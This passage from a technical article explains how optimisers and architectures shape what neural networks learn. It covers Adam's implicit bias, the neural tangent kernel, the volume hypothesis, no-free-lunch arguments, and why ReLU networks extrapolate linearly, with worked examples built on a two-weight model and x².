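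The rule works better for classification. The usual losses there keep falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle and only their direction matters. The *margin* is the smallest amount by which the model, with its weights scaled to size one, gets any training example right. For linear models that can separate the classes, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent with small enough steps approaches the largest possible margin, with size measured the same way for the margin as for the steps. For a single positive example at (1, 2), the direction with the largest margin is (1, 2) if size means Euclidean length and (1, 1) if it means the largest absolute entry.

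For Adam, the answer depends on details that engineers might regard as minor:

- **The stability constant.** *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites proofs that, for linear models, keeping the constant fixed leads to the largest Euclidean margin, while removing it leads to the largest margin by the largest-entry measure.
- **The batch size.** *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data on which Adam maximises the Euclidean margin if it processes one example at a time, but the largest-entry margin if it uses all the data at every step.
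- **The learning rate schedule.** Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that Adam behaves like sign descent late in training if the learning rate falls quickly enough. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, Adam's divisors, relative to one another, settle at values that depend on the whole history of the run. For deep linear networks, they prove that no squared norm describes the result for every run.

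### How a step changes predictions on unseen inputs

Each step uses only training examples but also changes the predictions for other inputs. Let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction f(x) with respect to the parameters. After a small step of size η on the squared error for one training example (x′, y′),

change in f(x) ≈ 2η · (y′ − f(x′)) · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

With several training examples, the change is the average of such terms. The function K, called the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how similar the gradients at two inputs are, and therefore how much training on one moves the prediction at the other.

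In the two-weight model, the gradient of the prediction is the input itself, so K is 5 for (1, 2) with itself and 1 for (1, 0) with (1, 2). Each gradient descent step therefore moves the prediction at (1, 0) by a fifth as much as the one at (1, 2). As the prediction at (1, 2) rises from 0 to 5, the one at (1, 0) rises from 0 to 1. For the input (2, −1), K is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the prediction stays at 0. Sign descent moves both weights equally instead of following the gradient, so the prediction at (1, 0) moves by a third as much as the one at (1, 2) and ends at 5/3.

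In the difference-of-squares model, K depends on the parameters:

K(x, x′) = 4(p₁² + q₁²)·x₁x₁′ + 4(p₂² + q₂²)·x₂x₂′

All the parameters start equal, so the ratio is again 1/5. If they start at 10, none of them has to change by more than about half a percent to fit the data. K hardly changes, and the prediction at (1, 0) ends close to 1. If they start at 0.01, the ratio falls from 1/5 to about 1/630 during training, which is why the prediction at (1, 0) ends so close to zero.

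When K stays nearly constant, training is in the *kernel regime*. The network then behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the entries of g(x) at the start of training. With squared error, training ends at the function closest to the starting one among those that fit the data, in a norm that K determines. Woodworth and colleagues cite a proof that, under technical conditions, a large class of models, including ReLU networks without biases, enters this regime as the scale of the starting parameters goes to infinity. Very wide networks can also be in the kernel regime, depending on how their starting values shrink as the width grows.

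The kernel picture fails when the parameters move far enough to change g(x), as they do from a small start. The equation still holds for each small step, but K changes at each step. Such training can adapt to the data in ways that a fixed kernel can't. Suppose only r of d inputs affect the answer. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm then needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d, while the least-norm solution needs a number proportional to d. With five relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants. Woodworth and colleagues argue that training outside the kernel regime is therefore more relevant to the success of deep learning. But the advantage depends on the target. If the true weights in our example were (1, 2), training from a small start would find the wrong weights and ordinary gradient descent would find the right ones.

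### Convolutional and fully connected networks

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a convolutional network whose first layer applies six filters of 3 × 3 weights at every position in an image. For a 28 × 28 image, these 54 weights produce 4,704 outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 784 × 4,704 = 3,687,936 weights. If most of these are zero and the rest repeat the 54 filter weights in the right places, the two layers compute the same function. ReLU units can also compute the max pooling that often follows a convolution, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). A large enough fully connected network can therefore compute everything the convolutional network can.

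But training leads the two models to different functions. Suppose the only training image has a single bright pixel, at position 3, and the answer is 1. If a linear model has a separate weight for each pixel, training on this image doesn't change its prediction for an image whose only bright pixel is at position 10, because K is zero for the two images. If all positions share one weight, K is 1 and the model predicts 1 for both.

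If someone shuffles the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, a fully connected network learns just as well on average as before. Rearranging its first-layer weights to match would undo the shuffle, and with independent random starting weights, both arrangements of those weights are equally likely. So nothing in the network or its training favours patterns of neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network loses accuracy, because its filters now cover pixels that weren't neighbours in the original picture. On ordinary photographs, where neighbouring pixels form edges and shapes, convolutional networks usually classify new images much better than fully connected networks trained on the same data.

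Architectures can differ in this way even when their hypothesis spaces are identical. Linear networks, which have no activation functions, can be an example. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a fully connected linear network with two layers finds the least-norm solution if its weights start infinitesimally close to zero. In our example, that solution is (1, 2). A network that connects each input to its own hidden unit favours sparse weights, as the difference-of-squares model does. Linear convolutional networks favour solutions with few nonzero frequency components. With two inputs, these components are w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. If we write each component as a difference of squares and start very near zero, w₁ − w₂ stays close to zero, and gradient descent ends near (5/3, 5/3).

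### Does gradient descent do the choosing, or the architecture?

Gradient descent may matter less than these examples suggest. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*: among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the state space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would probably find one that generalises well. The obvious test is *Guess and Check*, which draws random parameters until some fit the training data.

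Some functions are computed by many more weight settings than others. For example, a ReLU network with two hidden units, no biases and four weights that can each be 1 or −1 has 16 settings. Four compute the zero function, two compute |x| and only one computes 2·max(0, −x). If the training data are x = 1, y = 0, six settings fit, and four of those compute the zero function. Guess and Check therefore returns the zero function two times out of three, even though it uses no gradient.

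Pakman and colleagues review evidence that simple functions also have far more settings than complicated ones in larger networks. In an early experiment with a similar result, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes for a small network that had to separate points on spirals. Among the settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy.

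Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein objected to that study's experimental method and found in their own tests that Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

The two-weight model shows one way it can do worse. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only pairs whose prediction at (1, 2) is within 0.01 of 5, we keep about one pair in 3,400. Their predictions at (1, 0) average 1, which is what gradient descent predicts, but have a standard deviation of about 0.9. At (2, −1), their predictions vary as much as those of all the pairs drawn, because 2w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + 2w₂ are statistically independent.

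*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that wide networks can have the same problem. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The true table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, called rank one, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. The model is a product of weight matrices, with or without activation functions in between.

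As the layers get wider, the entries of a randomly drawn table become independent normal variables. Fitting the measured sums then gives no information about the unmeasured directions, so Guess and Check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. An existing theorem guarantees that gradient descent with small initial weights generalises well for two-layer networks with no activation function, given suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe the two results together are the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

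Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so if the true table has rank one, nearly every guess that fits is also close to the true table. The probability of a bad guess falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers. In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict.

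These theorems cover only part of the dispute. The width theorem requires an activation function with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which excludes the ReLU, and it fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit. The depth theorem applies only to networks without an activation function, and it assumes the weights are drawn differently. Alexander and colleagues couldn't test the ReLU either, because Guess and Check needed too many draws to find a fit.

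Pakman and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, whereas a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which mostly supported the volume hypothesis, used much larger training sets. To test the range in between, Pakman and colleagues estimated how many settings of a network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often, so they didn't have to rely on random guessing to find rare ones. They tested three convolutional networks on two sets of small images, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the amount of data grew.

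That would make both sides partly right, since the optimiser would matter more when data are scarce and the architecture would matter more when data are plentiful. But every weight in these networks was either 1 or −1, and the largest network had only about 152,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to today's networks.

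## Approximation inside the data and extrapolation beyond it

Test accuracy usually measures how well a network does on new inputs from the training distribution. *Extrapolation* is prediction on inputs outside the support of that distribution. If the training inputs are spread between 0 and 1, predicting at x = 10 is extrapolation.

### Support and convex hull

Another common definition of extrapolation uses the *convex hull* of the training examples, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between two of its points. With one input, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. With two, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a prediction as extrapolation if the new input lies outside the hull.

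The definitions can disagree in both directions. If the training inputs lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, the input 0 is inside the hull but outside the support. If they are spread between 0 and 1, a new input from the same distribution can be larger than all of them, which puts it inside the support but outside the hull. With n examples of a single continuous input, the probability that a new one falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1), or about 2% for 100 examples.

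When a network has many inputs, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the training data. Suppose an image has 784 pixels that vary independently. It can be inside the hull of 100 training images only if every pixel is within the range seen in training, and the probability of that is (99/101)⁷⁸⁴, about one in six million. More data help only slowly. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples and to 0 if there are fewer. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary.

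Pixels in real images aren't independent, but the result is similar. Balestriero and colleagues used a pretrained network to compute image features and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training set. With ten randomly chosen features, at least 90% were inside for each of three image collections. With 30 features, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image classification requires extrapolation in this sense, even with 64 features, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

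Image classifiers do well on test images that are nearly all outside the convex hull of the training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that networks extrapolate well beyond the training distribution. The test images came from that distribution, so errors on them count towards the risk.

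From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the support. In most of the examples below, the support is a single interval, and the hull of a large dataset is nearly the same interval. But a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval on the number line, so predicting at x = 10 never counts as extrapolation under this definition, even if nobody will ever draw a value near 10. For such distributions, the useful boundary is where examples become too rare to find in a realistic sample.

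### Two functions that agree on the data

The universal approximation theorem doesn't determine how a network extrapolates, and neither do the data. The argument has four steps:

1. Two continuous functions can agree on a compact set and differ outside it. For any number c, the function x² + c·max(0, x − 1) is continuous and equals x² between 0 and 1. At x = 10 it equals 100 + 9c, which can be any number at all.
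2. The theorem applies to every one of these functions. On the interval from 0 to 1 they are the same function, so a network that approximates one of them there approximates them all.
3. Examples from the interval can't tell them apart. The desired outputs are the same for every c, so the loss and its gradient are the same at every parameter setting.
4. Training from the same start, with the same random batches, therefore returns the same network whichever function is the true one.

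That network has only one output at x = 10. If the correct value could be 100 (c = 0) or 109 (c = 1), the network is wrong by at least 4.5 in one of the two cases. Its output there depends on the architecture, the starting values and the optimiser.

The theorem does not imply that networks always fail outside the data, because it does not cover inputs outside the chosen set. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) is therefore wrong to infer from it that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". If the chosen set is instead the interval from 0 to 10, the theorem guarantees that some network is close to x² on the whole interval, and it does not rule out finding that network by training on inputs between 0 and 1.

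Real measurements are noisy, so two functions can be hard to distinguish even if they differ slightly on the data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a limit on how reliably any statistical test can tell them apart. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the training distribution, σ the standard deviation of normally distributed noise and n the number of examples. The test's probability of identifying the correct function is at most Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) for at least one of the two, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this limit is 60% for 100 examples and 99.4% for 10,000. If the functions agree exactly on the training distribution, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any number of examples.

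Their main example compares sin x with its degree-nine Taylor polynomial. The two never differ by more than 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

### No free lunch, and targets that are not arbitrary

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, establish something similar for all learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. A learner who has tasted six kinds has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, and there are four possibilities for that pair. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right in one case, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner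 is right half the time on average.

The two kinds that the learner hasn't tasted may still be inside the support, so this theorem isn't about extrapolation. It also averages over every possible target, whereas the argument with x² uses only two targets. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorems no longer apply if the target is assumed to be smooth, but their own result still does, because both of their functions are smooth.

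The usual objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real targets aren't arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that giving all labellings the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because six tasted bowls then contain no information about the other two. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided". In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an algorithm biased towards simplicity that performs well on all structured problems, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

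Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the objection on real data. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Random data almost never have a short program, since at most one bit string in about 500,000 has a program 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables, and most of these sets of labels shrank far more than random labels would. They also found that networks have a corresponding bias towards simple patterns. Convolutional networks designed for photographs generalised on tables of advertising clicks and flight delays that had been rearranged as images. Even language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple number sequences.

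This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the no-free-lunch theorems make machine learning hopeless. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also says that a learner generalises well to the extent that it is aligned with the real world. But the answer only partly addresses the argument with x². A preference for short formulas selects x² over x² + 7·max(0, x − 1), but the learner has to supply that preference, because both formulas fit the data.

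More than one short formula also often fits the data. Aguilar and colleagues compare x² with 4^(x−1), which stays within 0.27 of it between 1 and 2, but at x = 10 the values are 100 and 262,144. The functions that are simplest for a network may also differ from those a mathematician would call simplest. For a ReLU network, the simplest continuation is a straight line, because it needs no further bends, while following x² takes more bends the further the curve extends.

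### The x² network outside its interval

The hand-built ReLU network for x² shows how little accuracy on the interval says about the outside. Beyond x = 1 all of its N units are switched on, and their sum is a single straight line:

f(x) = (2 − 1/N)·x − (1 − 1/N)

At x = 10 this equals 19 − 9/N, while the true value is 100.

| Units | Largest error between 0 and 1 | Output at x = 10 | Error at x = 10 |
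|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 14.5 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 18.91 | 81.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000025 | 18.991 | 81.009 |

Going from 10 units to 100 cuts the error inside the interval a hundredfold but changes the output at x = 10 by less than one. Adding more units only brings that output closer to 19, because to the right of the interval the network approaches 2x − 1, the tangent to the parabola at x = 1. To the left of the interval, all the units are off, so the output at x = −3 is 0 instead of 9.

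Adding one extra unit, 9.1·max(0, x − 1), to the ten-unit network would make it output the correct value, 100, at x = 10 without changing its output between 0 and 1. At x = 5, however, it would output 45 instead of 25. Gradient descent wouldn't find this correction from data between 0 and 1, because the extra unit outputs zero on all of it.

With seven zigzags, the deep network that builds x² computes the same function between 0 and 1 as the single-layer network with 128 units. But at x = 10, the single-layer network outputs 18.93, while the deep network outputs 14.5. The deep network's first zigzag gives t(10) = −18 and all later ones give 0, so its output is 10 + 18/4 = 14.5. Adding more zigzags does not change this output.

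Trained networks show the same contrast inside and outside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained networks with twelve ReLU units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points of x². With more points, the error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement must have come from better placement of the bends. In *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* (2020), pvonglehn trained 50 sigmoid units, also on x². The network matched the parabola closely on the training interval and departed from it immediately outside.

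### Straight lines beyond the training data

The output of every ReLU network becomes a straight line beyond its last bend, but that bend may be far from the training data. A network trained on x between 0 and 1 might have bends up to x = 1,000 and approximate x² up to that point.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines where a trained ReLU network's output becomes straight. Its theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared error in the kernel regime, which here means infinite width, suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitely small training steps. Moving outwards from the origin in any direction, the slope of the network's output in that direction approaches a constant, coming within ε of it at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The factor of proportionality depends on the training data and the direction, so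 the theorem doesn't guarantee that the output straightens right at the edge of the data.

Xu and colleagues rely on experiments for that. They trained ordinary networks with two or four layels on quadratic, cosine, square-root and other simple targets, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each one beyond the training range, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. They state in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they say this held in over 96% of cases. The 0.99 threshold is still demanding, since the parabola x², measured from 1 to 11, has an R² of about 0.96.

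The networks therefore failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which increases linearly in every direction from the origin.

The straight-line result applies far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) finds that in the kernel regime, extrapolation to points very close to the origin is quadratic. This can matter when the training inputs lie away from the origin and the new input lies near it.

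### When extrapolation succeeds

Xu and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions, that the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks works well for linear targets if the training data are varied enough. The support of the data has to include a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube with the origin inside it. As the number of examples grows, the network then converges to the true linear function, even far from the data.

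The condition is stricter than for a linear model. With two inputs, a linear model needs only the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the network also needs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), or enough other examples to replace them. Training the earlier two-unit network for |x| only on inputs between 0 and 1 left its outputs for negative inputs unchanged. In experiments, errors outside the data were much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason misleading correlations hurt extrapolation. For example, if every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, some directions are missing from the data.

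For other targets, the designer can build the nonlinear part into the model and leave only a linear part to learn. Finding the shortest route through a network of roads is an example. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each place:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If one neighbour is 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, and another is 5 km from the start and 1 km from u, the new distance to u is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1, which is 6 km. A *graph neural network* applies the same small network to every pair of neighbours and combines the results. If it takes the minimum of the results, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it adds them up, as many graph networks do, the small network also has to approximate the minimum. In the experiments, the version that took the minimum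 extrapolated much better to larger graphs and longer roads.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network normally has to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. Xu and colleagues computed that expression beforehand and supplied it as an input, which adds no information but makes the remaining task almost linear. Errors on unseen masses and distances fell. They also proved that the approach works in the kernel regime for a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections at any point in a graph, if the training graphs are varied enough.

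The activation function can also supply the nonlinear part. Networks with the activation z² and one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic targets well. Networks with four layers didn't, because stacking squares produces higher powers that fit the training data but diverge from the target outside it. Each of these successes depended on knowing what kind of function the target was.

### Periodic targets

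Ordinary networks cannot follow periodic targets, such as daily temperatures, far beyond the training data, because their outputs eventually become straight lines or level off. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves this for ReLU and tanh networks of any fixed depth and width. Unlike the theorem of Xu and colleagues, this result holds for every setting of the weights, so no training method can avoid it.

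Ziyin and colleagues propose an activation called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, where a controls the frequency. When a = 1, adding the outputs of two units, one given x and the other −x, cancels the linear terms and leaves 2·sin²(x) = 1 − cos(2x), which is periodic on the whole number line. In what they call a universal extrapolation theorem, they prove that wide enough Snake networks can approximate any continuous periodic function with piecewise continuous slope as closely as desired on the whole number line, not just on a bounded region.

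Like the universal approximation theorem, this result guarantees only that a suitable network exists. In an experiment by Ziyin and colleagues, a trained Snake network continued a sine wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. Plain sine activations can also express periodic functions, but Ziyin and colleagues found them harder to train, because shifting a unit's input by a full period leaves the function unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima.

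Their tests of ordinary activations also included a case where the two definitions of extrapolation differ. The training inputs ran from −5 to 5 with a gap between −1 and 1, which is inside the convex hull but outside the support. The network's output in the gap also depended on its activation function.

Aguilar and colleagues took the other route and changed the inputs. They trained two methods on sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One was a tanh network with five hidden layers. The other, SINDy, searches for a formula with few terms. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target's average size:

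| Method | Inputs | Error on the training interval | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Tanh network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| SINDy | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% |
| SINDy | sin x and cos x | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The errors on the training interval don't indicate how large the errors are outside it. The success in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the network receives the right answer as one of its inputs. Those inputs, sin x and cos x, also take the same values in every period, so the network receives no unfamiliar inputs outside the training interval.

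A bias towards periodic functions is harmful if the target isn't periodic. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, came within 8.9% of the sine without any special inputs. But when the data came from the degree-nine polynomial, TimesFM continued them roughly as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial.

### Symbolic models and neural networks

A *symbolic model* is a formula made of standard operations, like a law of physics. A simple one is c·x² + a·x + b. Three exact examples of x² with x between 0 and 1 determine its parameters. The model then gives 100 at x = 10, where the ReLU networks gave about 19.

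Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, ask why formulas extrapolate better than neural networks. For example, the equations of fluid flow describe both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. Their explanation is that formulas combine different kinds of building blocks, while a network repeats one kind. They classify a block by the differential equation it satisfies, such as y′ = y for an exponential or y″ = −y for a sine.

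They support this with a theorem: if a model's blocks aren't varied enough, some smooth function fits the training data and is still as far as you like from everything the model can compute. But the exact version assumes that all the blocks satisfy one linear differential equation with constant coefficients. Tanh units with arbitrary weights are universal approximators, which would be impossible if they all satisfied such an equation, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks. The proof also has a gap, because it adjusts the function by only a tiny amount at each data point, which isn't enough to fit the data unless the function was already close to the data.

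Their experiment is more informative, though small. They replaced a standard network with a sum of subnetworks of different depths. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh function. On electricity data, the improvement was about 23% for the shortest forecasts and 1% for the longest.

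The SINDy results suggest a simpler explanation: a formula extrapolates well if its available terms can express the target. Given sin x and cos x, SINDy continued the sine perfectly. Given only x, it continued the polynomial perfectly but was off by more than 9,999% on the sine. The tanh network's error on the sine was far smaller because its output levels off. So symbolic models aren't always the safer choice, since with the wrong terms their error can be much larger than a network's.

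Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its structure is equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is hard to dispute if generalising means giving exact answers at any distance from the data. But a model can give approximate answers close to the data without an equivalent structure. At x = 1.1, for example, the ten-unit network outputs 1.19, and the true value is 1.21.

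### What counts as a sensible continuation

Calling x² the sensible continuation and the straight line a failure relies on the formula, which the examples between 0 and 1 don't contain. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason, and add their own rule, which prefers functions whose differential equations take fewer bits to write down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point about learning in general. Many standard methods take a set of candidate functions as input alongside the data, and their guarantees are relative to that choice.

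Falling objects show why the choice matters. Without air, an object falls 4.905·t² metres in t seconds. With air resistance, a skydiver approaches a top speed of, say, 55 metres per second. During the first second, the two distances differ by less than 3 centimetres, so a rough measurement couldn't distinguish them. After 30 seconds, the formula without air gives about 4,400 metres, and the standard formula for air resistance gives about 1,440. A network that continued in a straight line from the first second would give about 290. The quadratic is right for an object falling on the Moon and the air-resistance formula for the skydiver, so choosing between them requires knowing which one is falling.

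## Can a network learn to extrapolate?

In the LessWrong post *The extrapolation problem* (2021), a blogger who writes as lsusr argued that today's networks can't extrapolate and that more data only widen the region where they interpolate. The strongest reply in the discussion under the post treats extrapolation as a function in its own right. Its input is a data set together with a question, and its output is an answer. The argument then has four steps:

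1. Some function E takes a data set D and a new input x and returns a good prediction, E(D, x).
2. Networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.
3. So some network approximates E.
4. So a network can learn to extrapolate.

If E is continuous and we consider only a compact set, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 doesn't follow, because it adds a claim about training. The commenter who made the argument conceded that there may be no feasible way to learn the right weights.

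### A rule for continuing curves

Suppose D consists of the values y₀, y₁ and y₂ of an unknown function at x = 0, ½ and 1, and the question is its value at x = 10. If the function is a polynomial of degree at most two, the answer is

E(D, 10) = 171·y₀ − 360·y₁ + 190·y₂

For x², the three values are 0, 0.25 and 1, so E gives −90 + 190 = 100, the correct value. The hand-built ReLU networks gave at most 19. A linear model with three weights computes E exactly, and gradient descent can find those weights if it is given a varied set of other parabolas with their values at 10. The whole argument, including step 4, therefore works for parabolas.

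The rule works because somebody chose the family of functions. The same rule gives 41.9 for 2ˣ at x = 10, where the true value is 1,024. No rule is good for every target, since a data set can have more than one correct continuation. Another commenter objected that the approximation theorem has to hold for all functions, while extrapolating means guessing a particular one. Fixing a way of guessing, such as a Bayesian average over a list of hypotheses, can answer this objection. But the theorem covers every continuous rule equally, including one that always answers zero, so it gives no reason to expect a good one.

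The new function also has a bounded domain. Suppose a ReLU network takes x as a fourth input, and the compact set allows x up to 10. Far enough beyond 10, the network's output is again a straight line in x and departs from the parabola. Training the network up to 10 requires tasks with answers for x up to 10, so a prediction there is no longer extrapolation for the network that learns E. The network can still be very useful, because it can predict the value of a new parabola at x = 10 from only three measurements between 0 and 1.

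Continuity can be a problem too. An error of 0.01 in y₁ changes the prediction at 10 by 3.6. If the rule always picks the shortest formula consistent with the data, the prediction may even jump when the data change slightly, and then step 2 doesn't apply.

### A theorem about learning to learn

Finn and Levine (2017) proved a version of step 3 in *Meta-Learning and Universality*. *Meta-learning* means training a model on many small learning tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. One approach feeds the data set and the question into a network together, so the universal approximation theorem applies directly. Another, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), learns only a set of starting parameters, which ordinary gradient descent then adjusts to the examples in each new task.

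Finn and Levine proved that relying on gradient descent doesn't limit which learning rules a model can carry out, if the network is deep enough. For any continuous function of one training example (x, y) and a question x*, any compact set of inputs and any tolerance, some deep ReLU network has starting parameters from which a single gradient step on (x, y) brings its answer to x* within the tolerance of the function's value. The result extends to several examples if the rule ignores their order and, for numerical answers with squared error, no two examples share an input.

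The proof builds a kind of look-up table. One part of the network detects which small cell the pair (x, x*) falls into. The gradient step then writes information about y into the weights, and the last part of the network reads out the answer for that combination. A single step can change each weight matrix only in a very limited way, so the construction stacks many matrices and spreads the information across them. Finn and Levine describe the proof as simple but inefficient. With five examples of a function of one variable, the rule takes 11 numbers as input. Dividing the range of each into ten cells gives a table with 10¹¹ entries, or about a billion if we ignore the order of the examples.

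The loss also matters, because the label has to be recoverable from the gradient. At an output of zero, the derivative of the squared error is −2y, which is −4 for y = 2 and −10 for y = 5. The derivative of the absolute error is −1 in both cases, so both labels produce the same step. The theorem therefore covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but not absolute error.

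None of this shows that meta-training finds the starting parameters, but Finn and Levine tested that with experiments. They trained MAML and two methods that read the data set as input on sine curves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π, giving five examples of each curve. The methods did about equally well on new curves from the same ranges, but MAML did better on curves with amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. This is probably because an unfamiliar data set is outside the support for a network that reads it as input, whereas gradient descent still reduces the error on the new examples. The test was fairly mild, though, because the new curves were still sines and shifting a sine by π only turns it upside down.

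### The argument from Turing completeness

The commenter similarly argued that if transformers are Turing complete and extrapolation is computable, then some transformer extrapolates. A system is *Turing complete* if it can carry out every computation that a *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can carry out.

Transformers are Turing complete only in an idealised form that can write and refer back to as many intermediate steps as it needs. Real models have limited context and precision. Whether extrapolation is computable depends on the rule. The rule for parabolas is computable, but computers can only approximate the ideal rule in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, which weighs every possible program by its length.

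As before, the conclusion is only that suitable weights exist. Gaussian elimination, which can recover a parity from examples, is also computable, but gradient descent from random weights still fails to learn large parities.

But this argument is stronger than the one from approximation in one respect, because a program isn't limited to a bounded set of inputs. The school method for addition, for example, works for numbers of any length. Researchers can test whether training on short sums leads to weights that carry out this method. If it did, the network would correctly add numbers much longer than any in its training data.

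### Problems longer than those in training

*Length generalisation* is the ability of a model trained on short inputs to give correct answers on longer ones. If the training sums have at most 15 digits, a 20-digit sum has zero probability under the training distribution, so length generalisation is extrapolation in the strict sense.

Whether a network can learn to extrapolate depends on the length of its training inputs as well as their number. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find that, for transformers with fixed precision, increasing the length can be exponentially more efficient than adding examples. For example, suppose one rule accepts every string with at least 1,000 a's and another requires at least 1,001. No number of strings shorter than 1,000 characters can distinguish the rules, but a single string of exactly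 1,000 a's can.

The main formal account of when length generalisation works uses a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many symbols so far meet some condition, and compare the counts. For example, a program can check that brackets match and never nest more than four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. For (()) the difference goes 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts. The same comparisons work however long the string is.

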